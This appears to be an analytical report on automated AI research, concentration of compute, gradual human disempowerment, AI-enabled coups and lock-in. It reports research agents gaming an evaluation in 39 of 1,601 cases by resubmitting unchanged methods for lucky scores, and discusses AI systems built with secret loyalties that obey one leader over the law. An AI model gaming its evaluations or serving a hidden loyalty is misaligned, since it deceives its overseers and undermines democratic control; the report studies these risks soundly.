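In the experiment closest to real succession, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65 percent on an audit of the ten failures. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. Sonnet therefore came close to Anthropic's own result with only about 2,400 training examples. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only the failures that Sonnet was trying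 to correct. The researchers also did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

Chen and colleagues found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4 percent, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. None of these cases became a reported result. However, the reviewer that confirmed them was another copy of Opus 4.8, so it may have shared the agents' blind spots.

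Around three quarters of the agents' methods used answers the faulty model had written itself. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also retrained models on their own answers, and those models became less safe. One difference is that Chen and colleagues measured safety after every attempt and kept only what helped. A successor's traits may therefore depend less on which model wrote its training data than on whether someone tests the result and acts on it.

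Such tests cover only faults that people have already identified. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents have nothing to work towards when a failure is new, or too rare for anyone to have built a test for it. If the legislature of 2030 wanted to change how a successor advises people on contested moral questions, its members would first have to agree on a test of good advice, which is much harder than agreeing that a model should not lie. They would then need someone with access to the model and enough compute to retrain it.

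## Who gains when computing power can replace researchers?

A government or company has so far needed both compute and researchers who know how to use it to retrain a model. Good researchers are scarce and can refuse a job, so buying chips was never enough. If AI systems can do the research, those chips can run the systems that replace the researchers. Whoever controls the most compute could then do the most to shape later models, and everyone else would have to ask for access or wait for a copy.

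### From tokens to researchers

The estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers comes from a single division:

10^13 tokens a day ÷ 5·10^5 tokens per researcher-day = 2·10^7 researchers

The first number is roughly what OpenAI's chips for inference (running finished models rather than training new ones) can produce. The second comes from a benchmark of AI research tasks, on which models wrote an average of 500,000 tokens in attempts lasting up to eight hours. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in the second number in either direction. If a day of research takes 5 million tokens, the chips could replace 2 million researchers, and if it takes 50,000, they could replace 200 million.

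Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* gives a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Epoch AI defined a day's work in two ways. The first uses the rate at which people think, about 380 words a minute or roughly 240,000 tokens in a working day, which would make OpenAI's output equal to that of 80 million people. The second uses the number of tokens GPT-5 needed for software tasks of known length, and gives between 2.4 and 24 million. An older approach, which compares OpenAI's chips with the estimated computing power of a human brain, gives only about 100,000. That is still ten times the roughly 10,000 people who worked at frontier companies, not all of whom were researchers.

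The figure of 20 million assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers will need about as much compute as today's systems, which are not as good. If an expert-level system needed a hundred times as much compute for a day's work, the same chips would replace 200,000 people. The figure also assumes that OpenAI would use all its inference chips for this work, leaving none for customers. If it used a tenth of them, it would have the equivalent of about 2 million researchers and could keep most of its business.

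Twenty million researcher equivalents would not produce ideas twenty million times as fast as one researcher. Copies of one model tend to have the same ideas. For example, nearly all of the Claude agents' methods for correcting sycophancy took the same approach. Some steps also have to wait for the results of others, and experiments compete for the same chips.

How much extra labour speeds up research depends on λ, the exponent from the innovation equation. Suppose a company with 2,000 researchers gains the equivalent of 20 million, ten thousand times as many. If λ is 0.5, research goes 100 times as fast (10,000^0.5), and if it is 0.3, about 16 times. These values of λ are only illustrative. Diminishing returns also limit the advantage of owning most of the compute. With λ at 0.5, a rival with a tenth of the chips would still do research about a third as fast (0.1^0.5). Its real disadvantage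 would probably be larger, because it could also run fewer experiments.

### Who has the chips?

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much compute five American developers were using in December 2025. It converts their various chips into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip.

| Developer | Compute in use (million H100s) | 90 percent interval |
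|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25 to 2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01 to 2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84 to 1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61 to 1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55 to 0.70 |

OpenAI may not have had more compute than Google DeepMind, since the intervals around their estimates overlap, and it had less than three times as much as the company in fifth place. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains that the estimates leave out Chinese developers because Epoch's researchers know the American industry better.

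Together the five used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's working AI chips were equivalent to about 16 million H100s if new chips take three months to install, or 12 million if they take six. The five developers' share was therefore between 38 and 51 percent. Much of the rest probably went to smaller developers and other kinds of AI, such as the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media.

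The leading AI companies' share of the world's AI compute is growing. OpenAI's compute rose about 17-fold in two years, and the company has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. A deliberately simple projection by Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI and Anthropic together have a fifth of the world's AI compute and that their compute grows a third faster than the total. They would then have two fifths after about two and a half years and around 80 percent after five. That pace may not last, because spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Once the leaders had absorbed most of the existing supply, fourfold annual growth in their compute would require that spending to more than double every year. Epoch AI therefore expects the leaders to slow down, to dominate the industry, or both.

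Many developers do not own the chips they use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about a quarter. All five are American, so the American share is at least 71 percent. China's share is harder to establish because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves out smuggled chips and does not record where chips are.

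OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, sometimes from competitors. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. The owner could decline to renew the lease, though it cannot tell Anthropic how to train Claude. Companies that do not design future models therefore have some power over them.

### Who decides what the chips do?

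A company's executives divide its compute between customers and research. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. The need for revenue limits this choice somewhat, because chips that run experiments earn nothing that day. Research also means giving up more revenue than before, since the price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026. But executives might decide that an automated research workforce is worth more than this year's sales. They could then move chips from customers to research, within the limits of their contracts, and outsiders might notice only higher prices or slower service.

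Boards and investors have formal power over executives, but may not be able to use it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and main supplier of compute. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. OpenAI could not operate without its staff, and Microsoft had offered to hire them and could supply the chips they needed.

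Governments can cut off compute by law. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the US Department of Commerce tightened its rules on renting data-centre capacity to Chinese companies, and that the Chinese developer Zhipu has reportedly delayed its releases because it has fewer advanced chips. A government could use similar powers at home, for good or bad reasons. Chan and colleagues warn that poorly designed controls could let a government slow research at every company except one it favours.

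### What if staff refuse?

The threat to leave OpenAI worked because the company needed its researchers. Google employees used the same leverage to restrain their company in 2018, when several thousand signed a letter against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. About a dozen resigned, and Google did not renew the contract. Staff can also tell journalists, regulators or courts what their employer is doing, which discourages executives from starting projects they would not want to defend in public.

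All of this weakens if AI systems can do the researchers' work. The company loses little from a refusal if agents can take over the next morning. In their paper on measuring AI R&D automation, Chan and colleagues warn that if companies need radically fewer researchers, a handful of people could make the decisions about dangerous capabilities with few checks from inside or outside the company.

A project is also easier to keep secret when fewer people know about it. Suppose each person on a secret project has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is over 99 percent with 500 people (1 − 0.99^500) and 18 percent with 20. The true chance with 20 could be lower still, because people's decisions to report are not independent and executives who wanted secrecy would choose the 20 for their loyalty.

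A small team is not always easier to control. If only 20 people understand a system, losing one of them may hurt the company more than losing one of 500. AI agents also leave detailed logs, and developers could train the agents to refuse illegal orders. But the company keeps the logs and does the training, so both protections depend on the people they are supposed to restrain.

Staff probably still have much of their leverage, because people choose the goals and supervise most of the agents' work. To follow how this changes, Chan and colleagues suggest tracking the number and seniority of researchers and the share of research spending that goes to compute. A rising share could mean that chips are replacing people, but it would also rise if a company trained larger models.

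### How soon do others catch up?

Concentrated compute matters less if everyone else soon gets models nearly as good as the leading developers'. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run, retrain and keep it. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on its capabilities index. Its earlier measurement was three months and 7 points. More recently, Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

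The gap is longer on some measures. On computer security tasks, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the leading open-weight model, GLM-5.3, more than half a year behind. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and suggests the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though running open models through outside providers may have made them look worse than they are. Tom's Hardware thinks Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as export controls tighten. Comparisons with released models also leave out the newer systems that companies use internally, so open models may be further behind the most advanced systems than these comparisons show.

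Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* also reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) think the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. The closed models also compete closely with each other. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi quotes an OpenAI researcher who points out that people can use GPT-6.2 Astra for $20 a month. thezvi also notes that the leading models tie on one widely used index unless Anthropic's runs at its most expensive setting.

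This is strong evidence that no company can keep a given level of ability to itself for long. It is weaker evidence about the balance of power between companies, because cheaper AI also helps whoever has the most chips. If running a researcher equivalent becomes 13 times cheaper for everyone, the largest developer can run 13 times as many, and its share of the total stays the same.

The significance of a four-month gap depends on how fast the leader is moving. If the leader moves at ten times today's pace, a four-month delay equals 40 months of progress at today's pace. The table shows the gap in months of progress at today's pace. The middle column assumes that followers always match the leader's models four months later. The last column assumes that they start four months behind and then continue at today's pace for a year.

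| Leader's pace | Gap if followers stay four months behind | Gap after a year if followers keep today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Same as today | 4 months | 4 months |
| Twice as fast | 8 months | 16 months |
| Ten times as fast | 40 months | 112 months |

So far, the open-weight data look most like the first row, since the measured gap has widened by only about a month. METR's finding that Anthropic now improves its models twice as fast does not necessarily mean the second row applies, because followers can use AI in their research too and METR's figure includes unreleased models.

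The 112-month lead in the bottom row would require far more automation than any company has achieved. It would also require followers to gain nothing from AI or from copying the leader, which is unlikely. But even 40 months is a long time in AI, about the time from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the models of mid-2026. Chan and colleagues argue that the checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while nobody can vastly out-think and out-execute the others. A 40-month lead might be enough to break those checks, for example if a state used it to turn a modest military advantage into a decisive one.

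### Using a model and deciding how to build the next one

Someone who pays $20 a month can use a model but has no say in how its developer trains the next one. The developer also decides which abilities to sell, as Anthropic did when it limited its strongest model's abilities in frontier AI research. There may be good safety reasons for this, but it means customers cannot use the model to build a research workforce as good as Anthropic's.

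Open weights give people much more control. A legislature that wanted a model with a different constitution could retrain an open-weight one on rented chips and keep it even if the original developer objected. It might also be able to build a respectable model from scratch without frontier-scale compute. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, the Chinese company Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with less than a tenth of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-5, and the model scored almost as well less than six months later.

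Catching up may be cheap partly because other developers have already paid for the original work. Tom's Hardware reports a widespread belief that Chinese developers owe much of their progress to distilling leading models, though several of them deny it. If the belief is right, followers depend on others' design choices and may copy some of the leading models' unintended traits. They would also fall further behind if leading companies made their outputs harder to copy. Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October 2026.

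Developers can also stop publishing their models' weights. Alibaba published those of a leading Qwen model in July 2025, but Epoch AI lists Qwen 3.6 Plus, from March 2026, as available only through Alibaba's service. People who have downloaded an older model can keep using it. A model that is several months or even years old may be good enough for handling benefit claims or drafting hospital letters, so the legislature of 2030 would probably have a usable replacement. But the legislature would still have no influence over what the companies with the most compute tell their automated researchers to build next.

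## What happens to democratic control when human labour is needed less?

Google's employees could stop a military contract in 2018 because the company needed them. Citizens have similar power over their governments. Elections are the most visible source of that power, but governments also need people to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the army. Firms need them as workers and customers. If AI systems take over most of that work, people could keep the right to vote but lose much of the power that comes from being needed.

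Events in South Korea in 2024 are an example of that power. On the night of 3 December, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. The 190 members who managed to get in voted unanimously to end martial law, and the soldiers withdrew. Martial law lasted about six hours. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to have members dragged out of the chamber and that he had not done so. Yoon denied giving the order. The Assembly had the authority to end martial law, but its vote took effect only because the soldiers did not prevent it.

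### Losing influence without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose this power without anyone planning to take it. They observe that economies, cultures and states give people roughly what they want, though far from perfectly. One reason is that people deliberately influence them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The other is that economies and states stop working without people, so whoever runs them has to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. This second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been present. If AI replaces people, both reasons weaken and people lose influence, which the paper calls gradual disempowerment.

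Workers earn money and spend it, so firms produce what workers want. Pay for labour has made up about 60 percent of American output for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to others. AI may compete with people in nearly all mental work, including the work they would otherwise move to. A firm that insists on close human supervision could then lose customers to one that does not. Employers and students would also stop investing in skills that AI seemed likely to acquire, so AI would replace people sooner.

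Kulveit and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model in which wages first grow as AI takes over tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. If the model is right, rising wages would be poor evidence that workers are safe. So far there is little sign of either phase, and most executives in the survey mentioned earlier had seen no effect of AI on employment at their firms.

People could lose influence over the economy and still live well. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and workers earn 60 of them. AI then triples output to 300, but the workers' share falls to 10 percent, or 30 units. A tax that moves 30 units, a tenth of output, from the owners of AI to the workers would restore the workers' old income. Restoring their old share would require moving 150 units, or half of output. A government might readily agree to the smaller tax but refuse the larger one. Kulveit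 and colleagues call losing influence while still living well "relative disempowerment". In absolute disempowerment, AI firms outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many cannot afford necessities. Much more would have to go wrong for that to happen, and voters would notice it sooner.

The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas and customs have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now write and recommend content, and may increasingly be its audience too. If a harmful idea no longer needs healthy human followers, it can do more damage before it dies out. AI could also test thousands of versions of a message before people learned to distrust it.

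Kulveit and colleagues' example is mild. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody, sometimes hostile persona called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, and the posts entered later models' training data. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in a model from another company. The example shows that a pattern can spread partly because machines reproduce it easily, but it doesn't show that such patterns can override what voters want.

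AI could replace the people a state relies on to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and apply the law. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that rulers developed more responsive institutions largely because they relied on their subjects for money, labour and military service. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. If it also has automated surveillance and security forces, it has less to fear from protests. If AI systems draft and interpret the law, citizens might need another AI system to find out what their rights are.

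### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between the economy, the state and public opinion can run in either direction, so the state may not protect people from the economy, and public opinion may not protect them from the state. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to shape both public opinion and regulation. AI companies could likewise use their profits to lobby for rules that let them replace more workers, and then have more profits to lobby with.

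Attempts to fix the problem can also move it elsewhere. Suppose a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income. Households can afford what they need again, but they now depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. If the government regulates AI-generated media to protect citizens from manipulation, it gains more control over what they hear. If voters take more decisions directly, whoever can manipulate public opinion gains more influence over the law.

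These connections are plausible, but nobody has measured how strong they are. This kind of loop can accelerate, but it can just as easily fade, as software progress does in the innovation equation when returns are below 1. If each loss of influence over the economy led to a much smaller loss of influence over the state, people could lose some influence and then stop losing more. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could become irreversible and even end in human extinction. Their argument supports the claim that there is a risk much better than it supports the claim that the process would go that far.

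### What oil states suggest

The closest historical parallel is the rentier state, which is funded by income from a resource such as oil rather than by taxes on its citizens. If governments listen to people because they need their taxes, rentier states should be less democratic, but political scientists disagree about whether they are.

*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) argued that earlier studies had confused the effect of natural resources with the effects of other differences between countries. Haber and Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases back to 1800, and found that growing reliance on resources was not associated with authoritarian rule. Many of their calculations suggested that resources helped democracy.

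In *The big oil change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and found that this holds only until the 1970s. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries became democratic more than twice as fast as those that produced at least $100 of oil per person, and five times as fast as those that produced at least $500. This is probably because foreign companies kept most of the profits until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the oil industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms, and the money began to go to the rulers.

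This supports the premise fairly well and suggests that who receives the profits matters more than where they come from. If AI companies kept most of their profits, governments would still need their citizens' taxes, though the companies might become too powerful to regulate. A government that collected the profits itself would be closer to an oil state.

But the finding concerns authoritarian countries that failed to become democratic, so it is only weak evidence about whether established democracies would stop being democratic. Andersen and Ross count Canada and the United States among the eleven countries that have been significant producers continuously since 1960, and Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is. Oil states may therefore be a better guide to how hard it is to win democratic rights than to how easily people lose them. However, oil states still need human soldiers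 and officials, and a highly automated state would need far fewer, so the comparison could understate the danger.

### Why people got the vote

The history of voting rights only partly supports the idea that people gain political power when the state needs their labour. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and many women over 30 in 1918, after relying on millions of soldiers and munitions workers during the war. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, when it was conscripting men of that age to fight in Vietnam. But New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without any such war, and Switzerland relied on women's work as much as its neighbours did but did not let them vote in national elections until 1971.

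American slavery is a more serious counterexample. Plantation owners depended completely on enslaved people's labour, and this dependence led them to use more force rather than grant them rights. Being needed gives people power only if they can withhold what others need from them.

People can also have power without being needed. Most pensioners do not work or fight, yet political parties compete for their support because they vote in large numbers. This suggests that democratic institutions can protect people who have little economic leverage, and it counts against the view that citizens would lose their influence as soon as they lost their jobs. But pensioners live in countries where other people, many of them their children, still work, pay taxes and serve in the police. If nobody had the leverage that comes from doing these things, elections would have to protect everyone without it.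 No country has tried this, so there is no historical evidence to show whether it would work.

### Loyal systems and exclusive access

Leaders might also deliberately use AI to avoid needing other people's cooperation. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but few were in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. Even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, some of whom may refuse orders. If AI systems that obeyed one leader replaced these people, that leader would no longer need their cooperation.

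Forethought does not expect AI systems to be blindly loyal by default, since the public and the courts would press for systems that follow the law. But loyalty to a leader could result from ordinary decisions. A company might train its AI engineers to follow any legal instruction, without further ethical limits, because those limits would slow the work. An army in a hurry might buy systems trained to obey both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule for when they conflict. Wars and other emergencies would make such shortcuts more likely.

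Even careful developers would find the rule hard to write, because presidents and ministers have legitimate authority, and in a constitutional crisis the authorities often disagree about what is legal. In Seoul, an automated force would have received orders from the president, as commander-in-chief, while the Assembly was voting to overrule him. A system trained to treat the president's reading of the law as correct could have kept Assembly members out and still been following the law as it was trained to interpret it.

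A leader could also weaken democracy without using soldiers. Governments often have legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. Cheap AI labour would let a leader use them all, for example to investigate every minor offence by political opponents. Today, officials who think such instructions are improper can delay or refuse them, or tell a journalist. Replacing these officials with obedient AI systems would remove that check. Forethought is especially worried about this happening in bodies that exist to limit a leader's power, such as electoral commissions.

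Leaders could gain a similar advantage if they alone had access to the most capable systems. They could get better advice on strategy, law and persuasion than anyone else, even if the government and army had automated very little. Fewer companies might have such systems, as the discussion of compute suggested, and fewer people within each company might be allowed to use them. Many employees now use the newest models. As models become more dangerous, companies will have good reasons to restrict access, such as making criminal misuse harder, but a chief executive or head of state might demand an exemption. If AI systems also did the research, fewer employees would need access.

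These are scenarios rather than forecasts. Forethought is concerned with AI that surpasses the best human experts in skills such as military planning, and acknowledged in April 2025 that this was far beyond the systems of the time. Competition would also make exclusive access to such AI hard to keep, unless progress became much faster. But a coup does not require a fully automated army. Some coups have succeeded with a few battalions because other units did not intervene.

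### Deciding in advance who can refuse

The Korean commander could decide that night whether to obey, but an AI system's developers make much of that decision during training, perhaps years before anyone gives the order. Whoever sets the aims of the systems that will staff an institution therefore decides in advance whose orders the institution can refuse.

Suppose a ministry replaces its caseworkers with a model, and a minister later tells it to delay payments in districts that voted for the opposition. Some human caseworkers would probably have objected or told the press. If the developers trained the model to treat the minister's decisions as final, it would delay the payments. If they trained it to refuse unlawful instructions and report them to a court, the ministry might follow the law more reliably than it does now. The developers' choice, which legislators may never have discussed,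 could therefore weaken or strengthen the legislature's control.

Soldiers can disagree about whether to obey an order, so a leader cannot be sure how many will follow it. If they are replaced by copies of one model, the copies will probably all reach the same conclusion. With sound training, every copy would refuse an illegal order, which is better protection than most armies offer, but if the training is flawed, every copy may obey.

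If executives control AI systems that obey only them, they could have those systems build successors that also obey only them, either openly or through the kind of secret loyalty discussed earlier. A government that bought these successors for its ministries or army would take over a chain of command that someone else had designed. To change it, the government would have to retrain or replace the systems, with help from people or models that were not loyal to the executives.

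### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for treating society as a passive recipient of technology. He argues that in their account every feedback loop makes matters worse and nobody organises effective opposition. Workers have often resisted new technology. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike, partly over AI, and won limits on how studios could use it. Jedlička notes that many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than the textile workers were.

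He also doubts that the loss of influence would be as uniform as Kulveit and colleagues suggest when they call it "global and permanent". The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States and might absorb the shock better, while the Chinese Communist Party can directly control how companies use AI.

This is a convincing objection to any claim that disempowerment is inevitable, but it is less reassuring about whether resistance would succeed. Jedlička himself says the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against them, and the soldiers obeyed. The screenwriters succeeded because the studios could not yet make good television without them. Strikes work while employers need the strikers, so a movement that waits until AI can do the work may act too late. Jedlička also expects people whose income depends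 on AI to become a powerful group that defends further automation. Kulveit and colleagues warn that countries which limit AI to protect human influence may fall behind those that do not.

### Does AI have to gain at people's expense?

Bales points out in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that AI systems could become powerful without people losing power. He distinguishes power over someone (the ability to make them do what they otherwise would not) from the power to do things. When one party has illegitimate power over another, the second has lost something. But a researcher who cures cancer gains wealth, and with it the power to do more, while patients gain too. Arguments that AI will become powerful are mainly about the power to do things, so it does not follow that people will lose power.

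Bales then distinguishes three kinds of loss. AI systems could dominate people by exercising illegitimate power over them. They could leave people unable to build decent lives, which he calls incapacitation. Or people could lose their influence over the direction of civilisation, which he calls disenfranchisement, even if they could still vote. He concludes that the most radical losses would require very strong assumptions, for example that AI systems pursue goals of enormous scope and can get what they want more easily by force than by trade. He considers the existing arguments for these assumptions speculative.

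This is a strong reply to people who think a violent AI takeover is likely, but Bales does not address gradual disempowerment. He explicitly excludes cases in which people use AI to seize power, or in which the world becomes too complex for people to steer. In the account by Kulveit and colleagues, disempowerment does not require any AI system to have vast ambitions, because firms and governments hand work over to AI for ordinary reasons.

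People could gain the power to do many things, such as getting excellent medical advice for almost nothing, while losing influence over what their society becomes. Anyone who fears that loss has to explain why useful AI would cause it, rather than assume that people lose whatever AI gains. The dependence argument is one such explanation, but it is only as strong as the evidence that governments listen to people because they need them.

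### Would people still have work?

Abundant AI chips could push wages down even if, as economists might argue, people will always have something to sell. Under comparative advantage, it can make sense to hire someone who is worse at everything if the better worker has more valuable things to do. Suppose a chip can spend an hour either on clerical work that takes a person an hour, or on research worth $50. If chips are scarce, a ministry has to pay about $50 for that hour, so a clerk who costs $30 keeps the job. If companies build so many chips that an hour costs $2, the ministry will pay the clerk no more than about $2.

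The clerk may have a comparative advantage in both cases, but could not live on the wage in the second. Trade based on comparative advantage can benefit both sides, but it does not guarantee a decent wage. People would also keep jobs that customers want a person to do, such as priest or footballer, but strikes in those jobs would put little pressure on a government. To have political leverage, people need to do work that a government could not manage without for even a few weeks.

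Nurses, electricians and police officers may keep such leverage longer than programmers, because their work is partly physical. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot now costs about $18 an hour to operate and that mass production could bring this below $1. But robots would need significant technical progress before they could match people at all physical tasks.

### Could voters own the machines?

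Citizens could own shares in AI companies, or governments could tax the companies' profits. Kulveit and colleagues recommend progressive taxes on AI revenue, which could easily keep people prosperous. But a government that pays its citizens an income can also reduce it. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Alaskans could at least vote against him, and he did not win a second term.

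Shares that citizens own directly would be harder to take away than a payment, but their owners would still rely on courts and police to protect them. Ownership also does not guarantee lasting influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite the blogger Beren Millidge, who notes that English landowners lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite starting with most of the wealth. The landowners declined over generations and often stayed rich, so their case gives little reason to fear for owners' living standards, but it does suggest that people who live on old assets can lose influence to those who control a rapidly growing industry.

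AI might also make citizens more effective. One reason 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* gives for not worrying too much about disempowerment is that advanced AI might help people solve it. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates that faithfully represent a person's interests and keep up with other AI systems. An assistant could read a 900-page bill overnight, explain how it would affect a particular family and find others who object to the same clause. Only organisations that can afford lawyers and lobbyists can do this now.

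Such assistants would mainly improve people's understanding, and they could also help them organise. They would be most valuable while courts and legislatures still respond to good arguments and large numbers of voters. If a government could safely ignore its citizens, excellent advice would not change that. Citizens would also have to trust the company that trained the assistant, whose other customers might include the government they were trying to challenge.

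### Which orders could the legislature enforce?

To withdraw its AI model, the legislature of 2030 would have to give several orders, and each would depend on different people.

| Order | Who would have to act | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop paying the company | Treasury officials and banks | The payment software relies on the model, and nobody else can run it |
| Process benefit claims without the model | Clerks, or another company's model | The clerks have left and no replacement is ready |
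| Let inspectors examine the model | The company's staff, then courts and police if they refuse | The data centre is in another country |
| Remove a minister who ignores the law | Officials, courts and police | The ministry runs on systems that obey the minister |

The legislature could prepare for the first three problems with money and foreign agreements. The fourth is different because the people who would normally enforce the law might no longer be there. Police officers and soldiers will very probably still be human in 2030, so a legislature in a stable democracy could expect to remove a minister from the building, but it might have more trouble taking control of the ministry's computers. If the systems accept instructions only from the minister's office, the benefit rules could stay as the minister left them until someone with the right access changed them.

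Human officials do not always carry out the law either. After the US Supreme Court ruled against school segregation in 1954, many state and local officials in the South refused to comply, and in 1957 President Eisenhower had to send soldiers to Little Rock so that nine Black students could attend school. Software that reliably followed the court's ruling would have served those students better than the officials did. So the legislature should not simply insist on keeping people in every post. Before it votes to withdraw the model, it should find out whose instructions the benefits system follows when the minister's orders conflict with the law, and who can change that behaviour.

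## When does a shift in power or values become hard to reverse?

How much a change restricts later choice depends heavily on what people would have to do to undo it. Suppose the legislature finds out too late that the benefits system follows only the minister's orders. Voters have lost little if the legislature can fix this within months, but if the fix takes thirty years, a generation will live under an arrangement it never chose.

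Lock-in is the usual name for a change that nobody can undo. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) defines it by how predictable the future becomes. A feature of the world locks in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes are likely afterwards. Human extinction would be a lock-in event. So would a war that raised one system of government's chance of prevailing to 95 percent, if five systems had each had a 20 percent chance before the war.

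The definition does not depend on whether anyone is able to reverse the change, because that is often unclear. For example, an AI system built to dislike a certain reform might be able to carry it out but never do so. Finnveden and colleagues admit that their definition has a drawback because it treats a ruler's rash decision the same way as the settled view of a society that has thought for a long time and remains open to changing its mind. Later voters would care about that difference, since they would still have a choice in the second case.

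In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows, but he prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" to "lock-in". "Lock-in" suggests a state that nobody can leave, yet some of the cases that worry him most involve rulers who could change society but never want to. It also suggests a sharp boundary where there is none. He uses "persistent path-dependence" for effects that could easily not have happened, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably change how good the future is. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on the forum LessWrong, requires effects to last only for centuries. Even a few decades would be long enough to matter to someone who hopes to vote in 2040.

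### What reversal takes

An ordinary law is the easiest change to reverse, because a later parliament can repeal it by majority vote. Even constitutional rules can be repealed. The United States banned alcohol by constitutional amendment in 1920 and repealed the ban in 1933.

Breaking up a dominant company takes longer, because the company can resist in court. The US government sued Standard Oil in 1906, and the Supreme Court ordered its break-up in 1911. Five years is a long time in AI, but AI companies can lose a lead quickly, as the short gap between open-weight and closed models suggests.

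A ministry that depends on one supplier has to change its own habits as well as its supplier if it wants to leave. Jedlička notes that lock-in often comes more from sunk costs, routines and the need to coordinate with others than from superior technology. A ministry might therefore keep a worse model because its forms, software and staff training are all built around it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) adds that AI platforms can create dependence by offering abilities customers cannot get elsewhere, and recommends examining such dependence before it becomes difficult to reverse. Where alternatives exist, even a deep dependence can shrink fairly quickly. Russia's share of the European Union's gas imports fell from about 45 percent in 2021 to about 15 percent in 2023, though the change was very expensive for the EU.

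Money cannot immediately replace lost expertise. In the 2000s the United States needed more of a secret material, code-named Fogbank, for its nuclear warheads, but had kept few records of how to make it. Almost everyone who knew had retired or left. Engineers needed years to work out how to make it again, though their predecessors had made it only about two decades earlier.

Releasing a model's weights is less reversible than anything described above, because nobody can recall the copies. Yet a release may take very little away from later voters, and it gives them a model they can keep and retrain. The exception is a model that helps people do something catastrophic, such as design a dangerous virus. Later governments could not withdraw that model, so they could only build defences.

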